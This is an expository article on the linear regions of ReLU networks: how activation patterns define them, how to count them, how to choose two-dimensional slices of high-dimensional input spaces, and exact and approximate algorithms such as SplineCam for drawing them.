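# Drawing the linear regions and power diagram cells of neural networks: methods, findings and limits

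## What linear regions are and why researchers draw them

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is an artificial neural network whose units all do the same calculation. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. The output is max(0, w·x + b), where x stands for the inputs, w for the weights and b for the bias. Each layer of units takes its input from the layer before, and training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

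A function built this way is piecewise linear. The input space divides into flat-sided pieces, usually called linear regions, which are polygons if there are two inputs. On each region, the output is an affine function of the input, meaning a matrix times the input plus a fixed offset. Researchers first counted the regions to measure how complicated a function a network can represent, and later began to draw them, hoping to see what a particular network has learned. Some also describe the regions as cells of a power diagram, which divides space by assigning each point to the nearest of a set of sites under an adjusted distance.

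The same holds for networks with other piecewise linear parts, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies a negative sum by a small constant where the ordinary ReLU outputs zero. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, contain networks of this kind as building blocks, but the same does not fully hold for transformers as a whole, as Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) acknowledge in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*.

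### One activation pattern, one affine function

At any given input, each unit is either on, meaning w·x + b is positive, or off. The list of these states is the input's activation pattern, which Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, write as a string of zeros and ones with one entry per unit. A unit outputs w·x + b when it is on and 0 when it is off, and both are affine functions of its input. As long as the pattern stays fixed, every layer is therefore affine. Composing affine functions gives another affine function, so the network's output is an affine function of its input.

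To work out which affine function it is, write W1 for the weight matrix of the first layer, with one row per unit, and b1 for its biases. Let D1 be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying by D1 sets the rows of the off units to zero. For a network of two layers the output is Ax + c, where

A = D2 W2 D1 W1

c = D2 W2 D1 b1 + D2 b2

A third layer multiplies the matrix and the offset from the left by D3 W3, then adds D3 b3 to the offset. Many networks end in a layer without ReLUs, and that layer has no D. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for any number of layers. The matrix A and the offset c together are the region map. We can find the map for a given input without a search, by running the input through the network, noting which units are on, and multiplying.

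The inputs that share one activation pattern form an activation region, or region for short, and all the regions together form the network's partition. Regions are always convex. Once the states of the earlier units are fixed, one linear inequality in the input determines whether a unit is on or off, so a region is the set of points that satisfy one such inequality per unit. If two points satisfy them all, so does every point on the straight line between them. Because the network's output is continuous, the region maps of two neighbouring regions have to agree everywhere on their common border.

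### A network with seven regions

An example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three units. The first layer has the units max(0, x1 − 2) and max(0, x2 − 2). The second layer has one unit, max(0, h), where h is the sum of the first-layer outputs minus 1. The network outputs the value of this unit.

A unit boundary is the set of inputs at which a unit switches between on and off. The boundaries of the first-layer units are the lines x1 = 2 and x2 = 2, which cut the plane into quarters. The formula for h is different in each quarter. Where both first-layer units are off, h is constant at −1. Where only the first is on, h = (x1 − 2) − 1 = x1 − 3. Where only the second is on, h = x2 − 3, and where both are on, h = x1 + x2 − 5.

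The third unit switches where h = 0. Its boundary follows the vertical line x1 = 3 up to the point (3, 2), turns 45 degrees, follows x1 + x2 = 5 to (2, 3), then turns another 45 degrees and continues left along x2 = 3. It never enters the quarter where both first-layer units are off, because h is −1 everywhere there. It cuts each of the other three quarters in two, which makes seven regions in total.

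| Units 1, 2 and 3 | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | x1 < 2, x2 < 2 | 0 |
| on, off, off | 2 < x1 < 3, x2 < 2 | 0 |
| off, on, off | x1 < 2, 2 < x2 < 3 | 0 |
| on, on, off | x1 > 2, x2 > 2, x1 + x2 < 5 | 0 |
| on, off, on | x1 > 3, x2 < 2 | x1 − 3 |
| off, on, on | x1 < 2, x2 > 3 | x2 − 3 |
| on, on, on | x1 > 2, x2 > 2, x1 + x2 > 5 | x1 + x2 − 5 |

The matrix formula gives the same outputs. In the fifth row, D1 keeps the first unit's row and zeroes the second's. W1 is the identity matrix, b1 is (−2, −2), W2 is the row (1, 1) and b2 is −1. A is therefore (1, 0) and c is −2 − 1 = −3, so the region map is x1 − 3.

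The boundary can bend only on the lines x1 = 2 and x2 = 2. Inside one quarter, the states of the first-layer units do not change, so h is a single affine function there and the set where it equals zero is a piece of a straight line. When the boundary crosses into another quarter, a first-layer unit switches and the formula for h changes. The two formulas agree on the border, so the boundary turns a corner there without breaking. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that, for all but a negligible set of weights, a unit's boundary is flat inside every region formed by the layers before it. Third-layer boundaries can therefore bend at both first-layer and second-layer boundaries, and the lines grow more crooked with every layer.

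The boundary of a unit in a later layer can also have several separate parts. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) gives an example with one input x. Two first-layer units output max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x), and a third unit is on where 4 times the first output plus 2 times the second exceeds 3. The third unit is therefore on below −1/2, off between −1/2 and 1/2, and on again above 1/2. It switches twice, while a first-layer unit can switch at most once along a straight line.

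### Activation regions and linear regions

The table has seven rows but only four different outputs. The first four regions all give 0 and together form one connected set. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) introduced the idea of a linear region and defined it by the function alone, as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the output is one affine function. By that definition the example has four linear regions. A drawing of its unit boundaries therefore includes two stretches of line across which the output does not change, namely x1 = 2 below (2, 3) and x2 = 2 to the left of (3, 2).

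Linear regions need not be convex either. If we reverse the sign of h, so that the third unit outputs max(0, −h), the seven activation regions stay where they are. The output is now zero on the three outer ones, which join into a single linear region that wraps around the rest. This region contains the points (4, 0) and (0, 4) but not their midpoint, (2, 2), where the output is 1.

Every activation region lies inside some linear region, and a linear region may contain several activation regions (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025, *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*). Much of the literature treats the two as the same. Serra and colleagues define a "linear region" by its activation pattern and remark that the other definition differs only in a few degenerate cases. According to Hanin and Rolnick, the two can differ only when all the units in some layer are off, so that earlier units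 no longer affect the output, or when the maps on two neighbouring regions happen to coincide. They also prove that for generic weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so in practice the two counts tend to be close. The three-unit network exaggerates the gap because its second layer has only one unit.

Still, the choice of definition can change the count substantially. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in use and traced small errors in published work to confusion between them. One of their example networks, with two inputs and six hidden units, has seven activation regions if two half-lines are included, but five if a region must have some area. It has three connected linear regions, and covering them with convex pieces takes at least four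 pieces.

### Counting regions

How many regions a single layer of m units can produce is an old question about lines. Suppose m lines lie in the plane, no two of them parallel and no three through the same point. Add one more. It crosses each of the m old lines at a different point, the crossings split it into m + 1 stretches, and each stretch cuts one existing region in two, so the new line adds m + 1 regions. Starting from the undivided plane and adding lines one at a time gives

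1 + m + m(m − 1)/2

regions. A post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street uses this to correct a natural mistake. Eight units have 2^8 = 256 conceivable activation patterns, but with two inputs only 37 of them can occur.

With n inputs the boundaries are hyperplanes of dimension n − 1, and the count becomes

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of m. This is a case of a theorem that Thomas Zaslavsky published in 1975. The sum behaves very differently depending on which of the two numbers is larger. If m is much larger than n, it is roughly m^n/n!, a polynomial in the number of units. If there are no more units than inputs, it equals 2^m, and every conceivable pattern does occur.

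Image classifiers are often in the second situation. Much of this research uses MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a network that classifies the images by digit has 784 inputs. A first layer of 200 units whose hyperplanes are in general position divides the 784-dimensional input space into 2^200 regions, about 10^60, and most of these contain no existing image.

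The argument about adding a line also works for bent boundaries, provided one counts the crossings. In the three-unit network, the bent boundary crosses each of the two earlier lines once. The crossings divide it into three stretches, each of which adds a region to the first four, making seven. Three straight lines would also have made seven, so the second layer gains nothing here. Larger networks are not guaranteed a gain either: Serra and colleagues draw one with six units in three layers that has 20 regions, while six units in a single layer can reach 22. Depth increases the number of regions beyond what a single layer can produce when a bent boundary crosses the same earlier boundary many times. The survey by Huchette and colleagues gives a simple example with one input between 0 and 1. Four units, their outputs added with alternating signs, produce a zigzag that goes up to 1, down to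 0, up to 1 and down to 0 again. When a second layer with the same weights takes this zigzag as input, each of the four slopes covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 and so produces a complete copy of the second layer's zigzag, for 16 pieces in total. Three such layers, with twelve units in all, give 64 pieces, while twelve units in a single layer can cut a line into at most 13.

### From counting to drawing

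Researchers first turned to linear regions to explain the advantage of depth. By 2013 deep networks regularly did better than shallow ones, but little theory explained why. Pascanu and colleagues reasoned that a ReLU network can follow a curved border between two classes only with straight pieces, so the number of pieces limits how closely it can follow the border. They called this number an upper bound on the network's flexibility. It is only an upper bound because the pieces share weights, so their slopes can't be set independently. They considered this a good thing, since a deep network with that many independent pieces would grossly overfit its data.

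Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that the maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. They explained this growth as folding. A layer that computes the absolute values of x1 and x2 lays the four quadrants of the plane on top of each other, like a sheet of paper folded twice, so any boundary that later layers add to the folded plane appears in all four quadrants of the original.

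These results concern the best possible choice of weights, and Hanin and Rolnick later found that the networks people train have far fewer regions than the maximum. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that works in general. They also prove that with two or more hidden layers, even a rough approximation is intractable under standard assumptions. A count also gives no information about where the regions are.

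The practice of drawing linear regions grew out of the same papers. Montúfar and colleagues displayed the weight matrices of individual linear pieces of a trained network to check whether its units folded the input space as the theory suggested. Raghu and colleagues drew the complete partition of a network with two inputs and three layers of four units, adding one layer at a time so that the bends are visible. The Jane Street post does something similar for a network trained to reproduce the firm's logo of rings, where circular shapes appear from the third layer on. For networks with thousands of inputs, the main tool is *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), which computes the exact regions on a slice, a two-dimensional plane that the user places in the input space.

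The pictures often show autoencoders as well as classifiers. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. An encoder turns an image into a few numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers back into an image. The space of these numbers is called the latent space. If it has only two dimensions, researchers can draw the decoder's partition without choosing a slice.

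Inside each linear region the network applies one affine function, so its function can bend only at the borders. It can bend often where borders are close together but remains affine across even a large region. Since training moves the borders, researchers hope drawings will show where in the input space the task required a more detailed function. Region density, the number of regions per unit of area near a point, might indicate this. Researchers are still pursuing the idea. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the number and shape of the regions, and how they change during training, to compare image encoders trained with and without labels. The LessWrong post *neural network polytopes colab notebook* offers interactive pictures of regions for intuition and as a possible route to interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs.

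Experiments on small networks lend the hope some support. Humayun and colleagues trained two networks of the same size to compute the distance from any point in the plane to an outline. One was trained on a simple outline and the other on a convoluted outline from the same image, which produced a much finer partition. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) plots every region of networks with five units per layer, trained on several functions of two variables. For the function chosen to provoke overfitting, tiny regions cluster near the centre and the regions near the edges are very uneven.

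In both experiments, the input has two dimensions and the researchers knew beforehand where the function was difficult, so they could check the picture against what they knew. The outcome is also not very surprising, since it takes many straight pieces to follow a crooked outline. An MNIST classifier is harder to check because nobody knows where its 784-dimensional task is difficult, and the drawing covers only a single plane through the input space.

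## Choosing the plane to draw, and what a slice leaves out

### Networks with two or three inputs

A network with two inputs needs no slice, because its whole partition can be drawn on a page. Humayun and colleagues tested SplineCam on such networks, trained to learn a picture or a shape. The inputs are the coordinates of a point, and the output is either the picture's brightness at that point or the point's signed distance from an outline (negative on one side, positive on the other). Readers can then lay the partition over the picture and compare the two.

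One of these networks has five layers of ten units and learned the brightness values of a greyscale image. All ten boundaries of its first layer cross the image, but only four of the ten in its last layer do. The other six units in the last layer are either on everywhere in the image or off everywhere. A unit that is always on still adds an affine term to the output, so a drawing of unit boundaries can omit units that matter even when it covers the whole input space of interest.

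Humayun and colleagues also trained a version with periodic position encoding, which passes the coordinates through sine and cosine waves before they enter the network. Networks with this encoding tend to fit images better and learn faster. A true sine wave would curve the unit boundaries, so they replaced it with an approximation of five straight pieces per period, which made little difference to performance. In the drawing, the boundaries of some units repeat at regular intervals across the image. A wave has the same value at points one period apart, so distant parts of the image can give the first ReLU layer the same input, and a unit that switches in one of these places switches in all of them. Counting each line as a separate unit would therefore overestimate the size of the network.

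Humayun and colleagues also trained a network with six layers of 256 units on an image with a section cut out. The network filled the gap with a smooth surface, and many unit boundaries run through the gap as well as around the edges of the foreground. Densely packed regions in an area therefore don't prove that the network had a lot of data there.

When a network has three inputs, a few slices can still show much of its structure. For a network that learned the signed distance to the surface of a model rabbit, the SplineCam paper shows the planes x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0. In these slices, many boundaries from the deeper layers run close to the rabbit's surface. The same approach is impractical for an MNIST classifier, because its input space has 306,936 pairs of axes and only two pixels vary on a plane parallel to any one pair.

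A slice that leaves out even one dimension can hide much of the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two highest class scores are equal. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes classifiers that learned to separate two circles, one inside the other, in a plane in three-dimensional space. Its drawings show the boundary on parallel planes at heights from −5 to 5. All the training data lie at height 0, so they do not determine how the boundary continues above and below. That depends on the optimisation algorithm and the length of training, and a drawing of the data plane alone would not show it.

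### From 784 inputs to two

To place a slice in a 784-dimensional input space, we choose a point x0 on it and two directions. The directions become the columns of a matrix T with 784 rows and two columns. Every point on the slice then has the form

x = x0 + Tu

where u is a pair of numbers, the position on the slice. Putting this into the first layer gives

W1x + b1 = (W1T)u + (W1x0 + b1)

On the slice x = x0 + Tu, where u has two coordinates, the first layer becomes that of a two-input network with weights W1T and biases W1x0 + b1. The later layers don't change, so the unit boundaries on the slice follow the same rules as in any two-input network. SplineCam uses this to do all its region-finding in two dimensions.

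Each polygon on the slice is exactly the part of one region that lies in the plane. Since regions are convex, this part is always in one piece, so different polygons belong to different regions.

Restricting the input to a slice also shrinks the affine map in each region. If the network computes Ax + c in a region, it computes (AT)u + (Ax0 + c) on the slice. For a classifier with 784 inputs and ten classes, A has 7,840 entries and AT has 20. Those 20 entries are the rates at which the ten scores change along the two chosen directions, and they leave out how the scores change along the other 782.

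If the columns of T are perpendicular and have length 1, distances between points on the slice equal their distances in the input space. But the nearest boundary to a point usually lies off the plane, so the point looks farther from a boundary on the slice than it is. For a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b, the true distance from x0 to its boundary is |w·x0 + b| divided by the length of w. On the slice, the divisor is only the length of the part of w that lies in the plane. For a randomly oriented plane in MNIST's 784-dimensional input space, the square of that length is on average 2/784 of the full square, so the boundary typically looks about 20 times as far away as it is. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured the distance to the nearest boundary in all 784 dimensions for 10,000 random points. Throughout training on MNIST, it averaged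 between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units, which is 0.002 to 0.008 for a network of 192 units.

### A plane through three images

Three points determine a plane, and these are often three images from the data set. Hanin and Rolnick used a 0, a 1 and a 2 from MNIST, and a network with three layers of 64 units. They drew the regions inside a square centred on the point in the plane that is equally far from all three images. As they expected, the number of regions was on the order of the square of the total number of units, about 40,000.

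The case for using images is that planes elsewhere can look empty. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, worked with CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they shuffled the pixels of three photographs and drew the plane through the results, coloured by predicted class, they saw large smooth areas with few features. They also prove that something like this has to happen if the output varies smoothly. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L/√n times the distance moved, where n is the number of pixel values. Then, for an image of random pixels, the chance that the output differs from its median by more than t is at most

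L e^(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072. With L = 1 and t = 0.1, the chance is below 1 in 10^80. Increasing L to 10 raises the bound to about 8%, so the result is much weaker for a network whose output can change abruptly.

The result also concerns the output, which can be nearly constant across many regions. Unit boundaries do not vanish far from the data. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, counted how often units switched along ellipses through the input space of an MNIST classifier. The rate was uniform along random ellipses. Along ellipses through three training images, it fell near each image and was higher between different digits than between examples of the same digit. A plane through training images therefore poorly represents the input space as a whole, while a random plane shows little of what happens near the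 data.

However, a plane through three digit images contains few realistic images. Each point on it is a weighted sum of the three digits, with weights that add up to 1. Halfway between two digits, both appear on top of each other at half brightness, and in the middle of the triangle all three overlap at a third of their brightness. Outside the triangle, at least one digit has a negative weight. Any pixel that only this digit covers then has a brightness below zero, so the point is not a possible image. Each of three different digits nearly always has pixels that the others don't cover, so the possible images fill the triangle and almost nothing outside it.

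The triangle between the three digits covers at most 32% of a square window that just encloses the circle through them. Somepalli and colleagues use a tighter window that extends a tenth beyond the images on each side, and the triangle still covers at most about a third of it. Within the triangle, only the areas near the corners look like digits. Novak and colleagues likewise expect mixtures of different digits to lie outside the space of natural images. They expect mixtures of the same digit to look more realistic, but caution that this need not hold for more complex data. A plane through three of the 60,000 MNIST training images will usually contain none of the others.

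Such planes are still useful for finding decision boundaries. If a network classifies the three digits correctly, its prediction has to change somewhere along each side of the triangle, so the picture must contain a decision boundary. The inputs on that boundary are also mixtures. When Humayun and colleagues sampled the boundary between two kinds of cat, every sample was a blend of the three photographs that defined the plane.

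### A plane through the origin

Another option is a plane through two images and the origin, the point where all inputs are zero. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the origin is a black image, and the line from it to an image of a digit shows that digit at increasing brightness. The regions on such a plane can look very different from those on a plane that misses the origin. Hanin and Rolnick show this in their paper on activation patterns, using an MNIST network with three layers of 64 units.

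The difference comes from the biases, which are often zero or close to zero when training starts. If they are exactly zero, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the sum in every unit by the same number, and no sum changes sign. No unit switches along a ray from the origin, so every region is a cone with its tip at the origin. A plane through the origin shows these cones as wedges that meet at one point, while a plane that misses the origin shows polygons, many of them closed. The 64 units of the first layer alone make 128 wedges on a plane through the origin, but 2,081 polygons on one that misses it if their lines are in general position.

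Hanin and Rolnick initialized their network with small random biases (standard deviation 0.001). On the plane through the origin and two digits, closed polygons therefore exist only in a small area around the origin, and the regions beyond it look like wedges. On the plane through three digits, the same untrained network shows no such structure. Multiplying all biases by a constant only scales the whole partition around the origin by that constant. Tiny biases therefore shrink the polygons on the plane through the origin without removing any.

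During training the biases grow, and the area with closed polygons expands. Much of the change across a series of snapshots may be regions moving outward from the origin, although it can look as if the network is making new regions around the digits. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions on the entire infinite plane so that the window would not affect their counts.

### A small square around one image

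Instead of joining several images, we can centre a square on one image and choose its two directions at random. Humayun and colleagues use such squares to measure region density around individual images. Every point on the square is the same image with faint noise added to every pixel. Some of their squares, around TinyImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, have an area of only 0.005. Even at a corner of such a square, the typical change in a pixel value is less than 0.0005, about a tenth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The square avoids impossible images, but it contains no variation that a person would notice, such as a thicker stroke or a different digit.

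The size of the window also affects the result. When Humayun and colleagues enlarged the squares around ten training images, the average area of the regions rose and then fell for some images. They suggest that the regions are small close to a training image and that larger ones come into view farther out. Averages from small and large windows are not comparable, even around the same image. The window also cuts off polygons at its edges, so infinite regions enter the average as finite areas.

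A window can leave out a large share of the polygons even in a simple network. In one of their examples, an untrained single layer of 1,000 units with 8,002 inputs, a square of area 4 around the origin contains 132,569 regions. The whole plane contains 500,501 if the lines are in general position.

### What lies outside the plane

By the counting formulas given earlier, a first layer of 100 units in general position divides the 784-dimensional input space into 2^100 regions, about 10^30, but divides a slice into at most 5,051 polygons. Any one plane therefore meets at most about 4 in every 10^27 regions. This fraction overstates the loss, because the 60,000 MNIST training images occupy at most 60,000 regions. Even so, a plane through three of those images is only certain to meet the regions that contain those three.

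The slice also gives no measure of the size of the regions it does meet. For example, the region in three dimensions given by 0 < x1 < 0.1 and 0 < x2 < 0.1, with no limit on x3, is an endless square column. The plane x3 = 0 cuts it crosswise and shows a square of area 0.01, while the plane x1 = 0.05 cuts it lengthwise and shows an endless strip.

In many MNIST networks, every region extends infinitely in some directions. The network whose regions Hanin and Rolnick drew has 64 units in its first layer, each with a vector of 784 weights. At least 720 independent directions in the input space are perpendicular to all 64 vectors. Moving in any of these directions changes no first-layer sum, so it changes nothing in later layers and never leaves the region. Every polygon in their pictures, however small, is therefore a cross-section of an infinite region, both before and after training. The argument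 fails if the first layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, as is usual in convolutional networks. Regions can then be bounded in every direction, though a slice still does not show how far they extend outside the plane.

The number of sides of the polygons might look like a clue to what a network has learned, but it is nearly fixed in advance. The crossings divide each of m lines in general position into m stretches, which makes m² in total. Each stretch is a side of two polygons. The average number of sides is therefore

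2m² / (1 + m + m(m − 1)/2)

which is 3.96 for 100 lines and approaches 4 as m grows. Bent boundaries behave in much the same way, since they too meet in crossings where four polygons touch. When Humayun and colleagues compared fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar data set of clothing, the number of regions ranged from 318 to 28,222. The average number of corners was 4 every time.

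Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that a region in a fully connected network with d inputs has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the depth, width or weights (apart from a negligible set of weights). This average is at most 4 for a plane and 1,568 for 784 inputs. They also prove that each region has at least as many neighbours as there are first-layer units or inputs, whichever is smaller. Every region in Hanin and Rolnick's 192-unit network therefore has between 64 and 192 neighbours, and a typical polygon on the slice shows about four of them.

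### Whether one slice is enough

Humayun and colleagues suggest that region statistics from a single slice could be accurate enough even for high-dimensional inputs. Their evidence comes from VGG11, a convolutional image classifier, trained on TinyImageNet. They placed 20 randomly oriented squares of area 0.005 around each of five training images and computed the average region area in each square. The standard deviation of the 20 averages was 13 to 30 times smaller, depending on the image, than the standard deviation of individual region areas within the square where those areas varied most.

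This comparison only weakly supports the suggestion, because averages vary less than single values anyway. If the areas were independent, an average over N regions would have a standard deviation √N times smaller than that of a single area, so about 170 regions would give a factor of 13 and about 920 a factor of 30. Areas on a slice are not fully independent, but averaging could still explain most of the effect. Choosing the square with the widest spread increases the factor further. A more informative test would compare the variation between orientations with the average area, or with the differences between images or networks that a researcher hopes to detect.

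One random orientation could still plausibly give a fair estimate of region density close to an image, because random directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions are much alike, each changing all the pixels a little. But the direction from one image to another is not random, and the test does not cover planes that contain it. The same supplement has three slices for a convolutional network, each through three cat photographs. Each slice has an area of 450, but they contain 60,455, 82,817 and 119,895 regions, so an estimate based on one slice could be wrong about another by a factor of two. Somepalli and colleagues averaged over 500 planes to measure how similar the decisions of two networks are.

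A stable average also doesn't show where the boundaries are. Two planes through the same image in a high-dimensional space normally share only that one point. Their squares can have the same number of regions and the same average region area even when a decision boundary crosses only one square. One slice may be enough to estimate density, but it cannot rule out a decision boundary near the image.

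The number of borders on the shortest route between any two regions has a limit that does not depend on the number of inputs. For a network with ℓ layers of at most m units, Gaines and Bi prove that this number is at most about (m + 1)^ℓ. The bound comes from counting the borders that a straight line between the two regions crosses. The line crosses each first-layer boundary at most once, so these boundaries divide it into at most m + 1 stretches. Within each stretch, every second-layer unit switches at most once, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

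Their experiments, with two to five inputs, mostly agree. In networks with four layers of 16 units, going from four inputs to five raised the average number of regions from about 620,000 to 5 million, while the longest of these shortest routes stayed at roughly 70 to 76 crossings. The agreement was weaker in networks with four layers of eight units, where this maximum rose from 37 crossings with four inputs to 48 with five.

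A plane through two images therefore always contains one route between them, the straight line. The number of borders along that line is an upper limit on how many one has to cross, though a route that leaves the plane may cross fewer. A slice is still not a small-scale model of the full partition, because the number of regions and the limit on their average number of neighbours both grow with the number of inputs.

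## Computing the regions on a plane

After choosing a plane and a window on it, we have to find the polygons inside the window. The main question is how to decide whether a unit switches anywhere in a given area. A grid of test points gives an approximate answer, while the other procedures below are exact up to rounding error.

### Colouring a grid of points

The simplest procedure only requires running the network on a grid of points in the window. We turn each grid position u into an input x0 + Tu, run the network on it, and record which units are on (the activation pattern) as a string of zeros and ones. Each distinct string gets its own colour. A million points take a million runs, which is quick for a small network.

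Because regions are convex, two points with the same string always lie in the same polygon. The number of distinct strings can be much lower than the number of regions, but it is almost never higher, with rare exceptions when a point falls exactly on a boundary. In the square with 132,569 regions that Humayun and colleagues computed, a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points would put about 7.5 points in an average region. A region with a tenth of the average area would get 0.75 points on average, so a randomly placed grid would miss it at least about a quarter of the time. Thin regions are especially easy to miss, because a strip narrower than the grid spacing can lie between two rows of points, however long it is.

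Trained networks do have regions small enough for a grid to miss. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with hidden layers of 15 and 5 units to predict the motion of a damped pendulum from its angle and speed. Its partition has 116 regions, many of them tiny pieces between closely packed boundaries. These pieces hardly affect the shape of the output, so a grid that misses them still gives a fair picture of the function but a poor count of its regions.

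The strings also show where a grid is too coarse. Crossing one boundary normally switches one unit, because the sums in later units change continuously and cannot jump past zero. If two adjacent grid points differ in three units, the line between them crosses at least three boundaries and passes through at least two other regions. Adding points along that line will often find those regions. This test can still miss a region, because a unit may switch twice between two grid points.

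Colouring a grid works for any network we can run, and a picture 1,000 pixels wide can't show much finer detail anyway. But we need an exact method to count regions or measure their areas.

### Testing every activation pattern

The procedure in the Jane Street post works with inequalities instead of points. It starts with the whole plane as the only region. For each layer, it takes every region found so far and tries every on/off combination of the layer's units. Each combination adds one inequality per unit to those that define the parent region. If some point satisfies all the inequalities, the combination defines a new region, and the procedure keeps it along with its affine map. Linear programming, a standard way to optimise a linear function under linear inequalities, can check this because solvers also detect when the inequalities contradict each other.

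The seven-region example network takes 12 tests. Four tests cover the on/off combinations of the two first-layer units, and all four combinations are possible. Each of the resulting quarters then needs two tests, one for the third unit being on and one for it being off. Only one of these eight tests fails, because the third unit cannot be on in the quarter where both first-layer units are off.

The output lists every region, however thin, with its inequalities and its map. The drawback is that a layer of m units needs 2^m tests per parent region. Jane Street's layers have eight units, so the first layer takes 256 tests and leaves 37 regions, and the second takes 37 × 256 = 9,472 tests. With 64 units, the first layer alone would take more than 10^19.

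Most of these tests are unnecessary. If we add the units of a layer one at a time, each new unit needs only two tests per existing region. For a first layer of 20 units on a plane, this takes 2,700 tests, compared with about a million for all combinations.

Solvers can also accept regions that have no area. They usually treat "greater than zero" as "at least zero", so a pattern passes even if its inequalities hold only at a single point. When three boundaries cross at one point, all eight patterns of the three units pass, although only six correspond to regions with any area.

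### Splitting polygons one unit at a time

Computing the regions on a plane doesn't require linear programs. Hanin and Rolnick store the regions along with the affine functions on them, and add the units one by one from the first hidden layer to the last. Within each polygon of the current partition, the sum in the new unit is an affine function h of the position. The largest and smallest values of h on the polygon occur at corners, so if h has the same sign at every corner, the unit does not switch inside the polygon, and the polygon stays whole. If the signs differ, the unit's boundary cuts the polygon in two.

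The cut is easy to find. Along a side from corner p to corner q where the sign changes, h is zero at the point

p + t(q − p), with t = h(p) / (h(p) − h(q))

A convex polygon has two such points, and the line between them is the cut. (If the boundary passes exactly through a corner, that corner is one end of the cut.)

For the example network, we start with the square from 0 to 4, whose corners are (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4). The first unit's sum, x1 − 2, is −2, 2, 2 and −2 at these corners. The sign changes along the bottom and the top, with t = 1/2 both times, so the cut runs from (2, 0) to (2, 4) and leaves two rectangles. The second unit's sum, x2 − 2, has both signs in each rectangle, so it cuts both and leaves four squares. The third unit's sum h then cuts three of the four squares:

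| Square | h | Values at the corners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower left | −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | no cut |
| lower right | x1 − 3 | −1, 1, 1, −1 | cut from (3, 0) to (3, 2) |
| upper left | x2 − 3 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | cut from (0, 3) to (2, 3) |
| upper right | x1 + x2 − 5 | −1, 1, 3, 1 | cut from (3, 2) to (2, 3) |

The number of polygons grows from 1 to 2, then 4, then 7. The procedure handles each square separately, but the three cuts meet end to end and form the bent boundary of the third unit.

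The procedure requires one sign test per unit and polygon. For 192 units and 20,000 final polygons, that is fewer than 4 million tests, each on about four corners. Hanin and Rolnick note that the procedure also works in three or more dimensions, but more slowly, because there are more regions.

Errors typically arise when a boundary passes through or very near an existing corner. The computed value of h at that corner is then close to zero, and rounding can give it the wrong sign. A wrong sign produces a sliver with practically no area, or a missing cut. A common precaution is to cut a polygon only if h is clearly positive at one corner and clearly negative at another.

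### The SplineCam algorithm

SplineCam adds a whole layer at once. Its input is a trained network, a polygon to serve as the window, and the matrix that places the window in the input space. In a polygon where the earlier layers compute Ax + c, a unit with weights w and bias b switches where

w·(Ax + c) + b = 0

On the slice, this is the equation of a straight line. SplineCam finds all the points where these lines cross each other or the sides of the polygon, sorts the points along each line, and connects neighbouring points with edges. The faces of the resulting graph are the new polygons.

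To find the faces, the program starts with one side of the original polygon and searches the graph for the shortest path between its ends that doesn't use that side. It uses breadth-first search, which visits all points one edge away, then all points two edges away, and so on. The path and the side together enclose one new polygon. The program then repeats the search from each inner edge of the path, in the opposite direction, to find the polygon on the other side of that edge. It can use each inner edge once in each direction and each outer side only once, so it does not trace the same polygon twice. It stops when the queue of edges is empty.

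SplineCam then runs the centre of each new polygon through the layer to determine which units are on, updates the affine maps and continues with the next layer. If a classifier has two classes and a single output, the decision boundary is where that output is zero, so the program finds it the same way it finds a unit boundary.

Humayun and colleagues call SplineCam the first exact method that is fast, scalable and suitable for many architectures. Hanin and Rolnick had already computed exact partitions of a plane in 2019, and *SyReNN* (2021) presents a tool that computes the exact partition of a line segment or polygon in the input space of any network with piecewise linear layers.

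Since n lines can cross at up to n(n − 1)/2 points, the work for one layer grows at most with the square of its number of units. Humayun and colleagues report these times on a machine with eight graphics processors:

| Network | Regions | Time | Regions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer of 1,000 units, 8,002 inputs | 132,569 | 134 seconds | 989 |
| convolutional network for two kinds of cat, first slice | 60,455 | 5.0 minutes | 201 |
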